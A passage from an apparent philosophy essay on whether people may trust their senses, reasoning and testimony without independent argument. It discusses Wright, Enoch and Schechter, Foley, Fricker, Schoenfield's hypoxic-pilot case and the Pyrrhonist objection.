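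Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins make this objection to Wright. Jenkins notes that the thought of a deceiving demon hardly changes what it is practical to do, which is to trust our senses and hope for the best. But the thought still troubles us, so it must threaten something other than our practical reasons, and more practical reasons won't remove the threat.

Wright answers that the goal a practical reason serves determines what kind of reason it is. If the prize in Pascal's wager were the relief of poverty, the reason to believe would be moral. If the goal is truth and understanding, Wright thinks the reason is epistemic, meaning it concerns knowledge and reasonable belief.

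Wright then gives an example that counts against his own answer. A demon offers to teach him powerful new methods of discovering mathematical truths if he will first believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, without proof. Believing it would lead him to many more truths, but something is still wrong with the belief, because he has no evidence for it. Wright therefore adds that an entitlement must not compromise any legitimate standard for belief. He thinks that accepting the demon's offer compromises such a standard, but that trusting our basic sources doesn't, because all reflective inquiry depends on such trust. This condition seems right, but it makes the bet much less important than whether any legitimate standard forbids the trust.

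Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, also start from Reichenbach, but they consider what a person needs to do instead of what she stands to gain. They think that rationality requires people to engage in certain projects, such as making sense of the world, deciding what to do and evaluating their own thinking. In the absence of reasons against it, a person is justified in using a basic method if:

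1. It is possible for her to succeed in a required project by using the method.
2. It is impossible for her to succeed in that project if the method is ineffective.

Enoch and Schechter's main example is inference to the best explanation. People use it when they see wet streets and conclude that it has rained, because rain best explains the wet streets. If such inferences are no good, nobody can make sense of the world, whereas people could still do so if wishful thinking were worthless. The account doesn't require a person to have any view about her methods, so it also applies to small children. Enoch and Schechter think a person who refused to use inference to the best explanation would be open to rational criticism, so on their view people are required to rely on it.

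Needing a method to work may not justify believing its results. Suppose a doctor faces a plague with a single untested drug. She ought to try to save her patients, and she can't if the drug is ineffective. She is right to give them the drug, but she shouldn't believe that it will work. Enoch and Schechter can reply that they are discussing only basic methods, and that the doctor has other ways of testing the drug. That is reasonable, but it makes the case for trust depend on having no other way to check, as well as on the importance of the project.

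They also say that justification, as they mean it, is closely tied to responsibility and blame. Their account may therefore show only that people act responsibly in trusting their basic methods. That is still more than an excuse based on inability, because it doesn't extend to the feverish man's belief about the wallpaper. In *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods*, Schechter later criticized the use of a general conception of epistemic responsibility to motivate internalist accounts of why people may use such methods.

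### From trusting oneself to trusting others

Richard Foley accepts that nobody can show that her faculties are reliable without using them. He thinks a person's beliefs are rational if they would survive her own careful criticism. Fricker objects that he doesn't worry enough that reflection could give a person reason to distrust her faculties, and that he says too little about why those faculties deserve trust in the first place.

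Foley argues that people who trust themselves should also give other people some initial trust. A person gets many of her beliefs from those around her, and their senses and brains are much like her own. He thinks she is inconsistent if she trusts herself without proof but refuses to trust them. Linda Zagzebski argues similarly that because nearly everyone else has the same faculties as we do, we should presume in favor of the beliefs they form using those faculties.

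Fricker replies that whether self-trust commits someone to trusting others depends on what self-trust involves. If a woman *believes* that she is reliable because of certain features, she should expect other people with those features to be reliable too. But she still has to find out which features matter. A normal human brain is enough to make people reliable about whether it is raining, which they seldom need to tell one another, but being reliable about which laptop to buy also takes care and special knowledge. Often the comparison with herself is irrelevant, since she can know that her doctor is well trained even if she has no medical knowledge.

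Perhaps the woman has no opinion about her reliability and merely relies on her faculties. Foley then needs a principle that people should treat like cases alike. Fricker imagines someone who escapes a predator by running across a rotten-looking bridge, the only way over a ravine. She isn't inconsistent if she later refuses to cross a similar bridge when nothing is chasing her. Similarly, having to trust oneself doesn't commit one to trusting others when one has a choice.

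This is convincing if the only defense of self-trust is that people can't avoid it. But if self-trust is reasonable because inquiry has to start somewhere, some trust in others may be reasonable for the same reason. Nobody could learn a language or her own date of birth without believing what people told her. Fricker accepts that everyone at first trusts uncritically what others teach, and that adults can therefore check particular speakers but can't independently check everything they have learned from others. So Foley may be right that we should begin with some trust in others, although his analogy with self-trust doesn't establish it.

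Robert Pasnau thinks self-trust is also valuable for its own sake. Suppose two equally intelligent and well-informed friends disagree about taxes and can't persuade each other. Pasnau allows that, judged only by their evidence, both should sometimes suspend judgment in such cases. But he thinks the value of trusting one's own judgment can still make it acceptable, though not required, for them to keep their views. In *Belief in a Fallen World*, he argues more generally that following the evidence isn't always enough for people who want to live meaningful lives, especially religious people.

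The value of self-trust may explain why it seems spineless to give up one's political opinions whenever a clever friend disagrees. But Pasnau thinks self-trust has this value even in a person whose view of the world is false and irrational. If so, its value doesn't make it reasonable as a way to reach the truth.

### Why not astrology?

If people may trust their eyes without an argument, an astrologer can ask why he may not trust astrology in the same way. Alvin Plantinga, who holds that belief in God can be basic, discussed a well-known version of this objection. A critic might ask whether belief in the Great Pumpkin could then be basic too. In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Linus believes that the Great Pumpkin rises out of a pumpkin patch every Halloween. Plantinga replied that allowing some beliefs to be basic doesn't commit him to allowing just any. He is right, but we still need a way to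 tell which beliefs are acceptable as basic.

*Faith and Epistemology* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with a legend about Cardinal Bellarmine, who supposedly refused to look through Galileo's telescope because he had the Bible. Both men could cite a good record, Galileo for observation and Bellarmine for his religious tradition, but each judged that record by his own method. The paper argues that two such people may have no neutral ground and still not be equally rational. It holds that trusting a method despite an apparent weakness is justified if the weakness isn't real. This seems right, but Bellarmine and Galileo could both accept it and claim that their own methods have no real weakness.

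There are several possible limits on what a person may take on trust. One might require that no other source could do the same job, that all inquiry uses the source, that its users could find reason to stop trusting it, or that it has passed tests it could have failed. They give different results:

| | No other source could replace it | All inquiry uses it | Users could find reason to stop | It has passed tests |
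|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense perception | Yes as a whole, but not sight alone | Only inquiry into the world around us | Yes, for each sense | Yes |
| Induction | Yes | Nearly all | Yes, for particular inferences | Yes, if past tests count |
| Testimony | For some facts | No, though it teaches us language | Yes | Some speakers have |
| Moral intuition | Probably | No | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Religious belief | Disputed | No | Depends on the believer | Few clear tests |
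| Astrology | No | No | If the forecasts are definite | No |
| The Great Pumpkin | No | No | Yes | No |

Requiring that no other source could replace a trusted source excludes astrology, because anyone can wait and see what happens. But it also excludes sight, if touch counts as a replacement, and it might admit a village's special sense for invisible spirits. A much stricter requirement is that all inquiry must use the source. This admits memory, simple logic, and perhaps induction, but not the senses, since people can do arithmetic with their eyes shut.

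Requiring only that trust be open to defeat permits too much. Linus could decide to give up his belief in the Great Pumpkin if the pumpkin patch is empty this Halloween. His trust would then be open to correction, but he would have had no better reason to start with the Great Pumpkin than with any other invented figure. Requiring that a source has survived tests excludes astrology and the Great Pumpkin, but this can't be a condition on the trust people start with, because nobody can test a source without already trusting something.

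Combining the limits is more promising. A person may start by trusting the sources she needs to inquire at all, provided she stays open to evidence against them. She should then use these sources to check any others, so far as she can. The senses qualify as a group because nobody can begin to learn about the world without them.

This gives a good answer to the astrologer. Like people who consult an oracle, he already relies on his eyes and memory and can use them to test his forecasts. Other people can use their eyes and memory without any charts. Similarly, Bellarmine needed his eyes to read the Bible. The astrologer therefore can't claim that his trust in the stars has the same status as everyone's trust in their eyes, though this doesn't prove that eyes are reliable.

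At first, it is permissible to trust testimony without argument because children can't do without it. As they grow up, they can increasingly check who deserves to be believed. Fricker notes that many people also acquire their religious beliefs from others, and she thinks such beliefs are justified only if the believer has critically examined her teachers' credentials. This can be difficult if those teachers presented certain authorities as beyond question, because the believer's trust then becomes blinding and she tends to reject any evidence against them.

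Other people base their religious beliefs on their own experience. Hannah, the convert in Moon's example, could find reason to give up her belief, so her trust is open to correction. But she could inquire into everything else without it, so the combined limit doesn't let her start with it. She may object that moral intuition is in the same position, since physicists don't need it and few tests could show it to be wrong.

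Enoch and Schechter could answer that everyone has to decide what to do, and can't do so using only sight and memory. Hannah might say that everyone is also required to seek God. But she would probably have to defend this by relying on her religious belief, whereas she and her critics agree that they must decide what to do. This difference is some reason to treat the two cases differently. It won't persuade someone who thinks people can decide what to do just by considering what they want.

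### When to withdraw trust

Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* adapts an example from Adam Elga in which a person learns that her own thinking may have gone wrong. A cargo pilot is flying from London to Philadelphia when her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles without stopping. At first she thinks the chance is 50 percent. She then reads her instruments, which she knows will strongly favor one answer or the other, and concludes that she has enough. Ground control warns her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing, and that pilots in this condition do no better than chance at such problems. She has in fact reasoned correctly, but she has every reason to believe the warning.

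Many philosophers think that her confidence should return to about 50 percent. Evidence of this kind is called a higher-order defeater, because it concerns how well she judged her evidence, not how much fuel she has. The result makes sense if she treats her conclusion like the reading of an instrument. Suppose she normally gets such problems right 95 percent of the time:

| Her confidence before reasoning | After she concludes "enough fuel" | After the warning |
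|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The warning removes only the confidence she gained from the suspect reasoning. If she already had good grounds for 80 percent confidence, she keeps them.

However, this is hard to reconcile with ordinary Bayesian rules. Before takeoff, the pilot could have asked how likely she was to have enough fuel if the instruments gave these readings. Her later lack of oxygen doesn't change the answer, because hypoxia doesn't affect how much fuel she has. So if the readings make it 95 percent likely that she has enough, the usual rules imply that she should remain 95 percent confident even after the warning.

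Schoenfield argues that it is incoherent to try to solve this by treating the pilot's reasoning as an instrument that indicates which conclusion is rational. To end up at 50 percent, the pilot must have started out unsure whether the readings supported "enough fuel". But then the readings alone wouldn't have made it rational for her to be confident, as they did in the example.

Schoenfield suggests distinguishing the answer a person would give at once from the one she would give after careful thought. At first, the pilot has no immediate answer and treats her considered answer as if it came from an expert. After the warning, she stops treating it that way. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what people do in such cases, not as a theory of perfect rationality, and it is a plausible description.

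The pilot also can't dismiss the warning by rechecking her calculation and finding that it still looks right. She needs to judge her reliability without relying on that reasoning. *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends a similar requirement for people deciding how seriously to take an opponent. A person can meet this requirement for one piece of reasoning but not for all of her thinking at once. The pilot still has to trust her hearing and her understanding of what ground control said. If hypoxia had affected those too, she couldn't have used the warning.

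People often try to undermine a belief by naming its cause, as in "you're only an atheist because your parents were". Roger White, who named this kind of challenge "you just believe that because", argues against the view that people should generally give up their beliefs in response. Every belief has some cause, and a cause undermines a belief when there is reason to think it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. "You only believe the train leaves at 9:10 because you read the timetable" is therefore no criticism unless the timetable is a fake.

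This helps with the worry that *noticing* we have no independent argument for our senses is a reason to stop trusting them. The warning counts against the pilot's conclusion because it indicates that her reasoning was unreliable. But we would lack an independent argument for our senses whether or not they were reliable, so noticing that we lack one shouldn't change our confidence in them. This doesn't tell us how confident to be in the first place.

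### The Pyrrhonist's last objection

A Pyrrhonist can reply that all these defenses rely on sources whose trustworthiness is in question. Even the combined limit on what people may trust is a claim that someone has to accept. If nobody can argue for a permission to trust without relying on it, the Pyrrhonist will say that the permission is only an assumption and that Agrippa's mode of hypothesis applies.

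A person can have a permission without being able to defend it. Wright compares entitlements with moral rights, which people have even if they have never heard of rights. But this doesn't show whether such a permission exists.

Wright's better reply is to question the standard behind the objection, that people should accept nothing without evidence. He calls this the Evidential Ideal. But something counts as evidence only for a person who takes other things for granted. A train on the platform is evidence that the service is running only for someone who trusts her eyes. So nobody can follow the evidence without trusting something she has no evidence for. Wright compares regretting this to regretting that not everyone can be at the front of a queue.

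A skeptic may respond that people *can* meet the standard, by giving up inquiry altogether. Wright is inclined to agree, but he asks why we should then regard the standard as an ideal. If a moral code forbade all action in case somebody got hurt, we would conclude that the code was flawed. Likewise, a standard for reasonable inquiry that forbids all inquiry is not a good standard.

This removes the main reason for thinking it unreasonable to trust our senses by default, though it doesn't prove that they are reliable or that everyone must trust them. It also supports calling such trust permissible, not just excusable. The feverish man breaks standards that a healthy person can follow, such as checking what he sees against what others see, but nobody could follow the standard that default trust breaks and still inquire.

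A Pyrrhonist may answer that he never accepted the Evidential Ideal and only borrowed it from his opponents. He can then suspend judgment about whether trust is permitted, but if his opponents give up the ideal, he can no longer use it against them. If he also wants to keep looking for the truth, as Sextus said Pyrrhonists do, he will have to rely on his memory of what he has already found.
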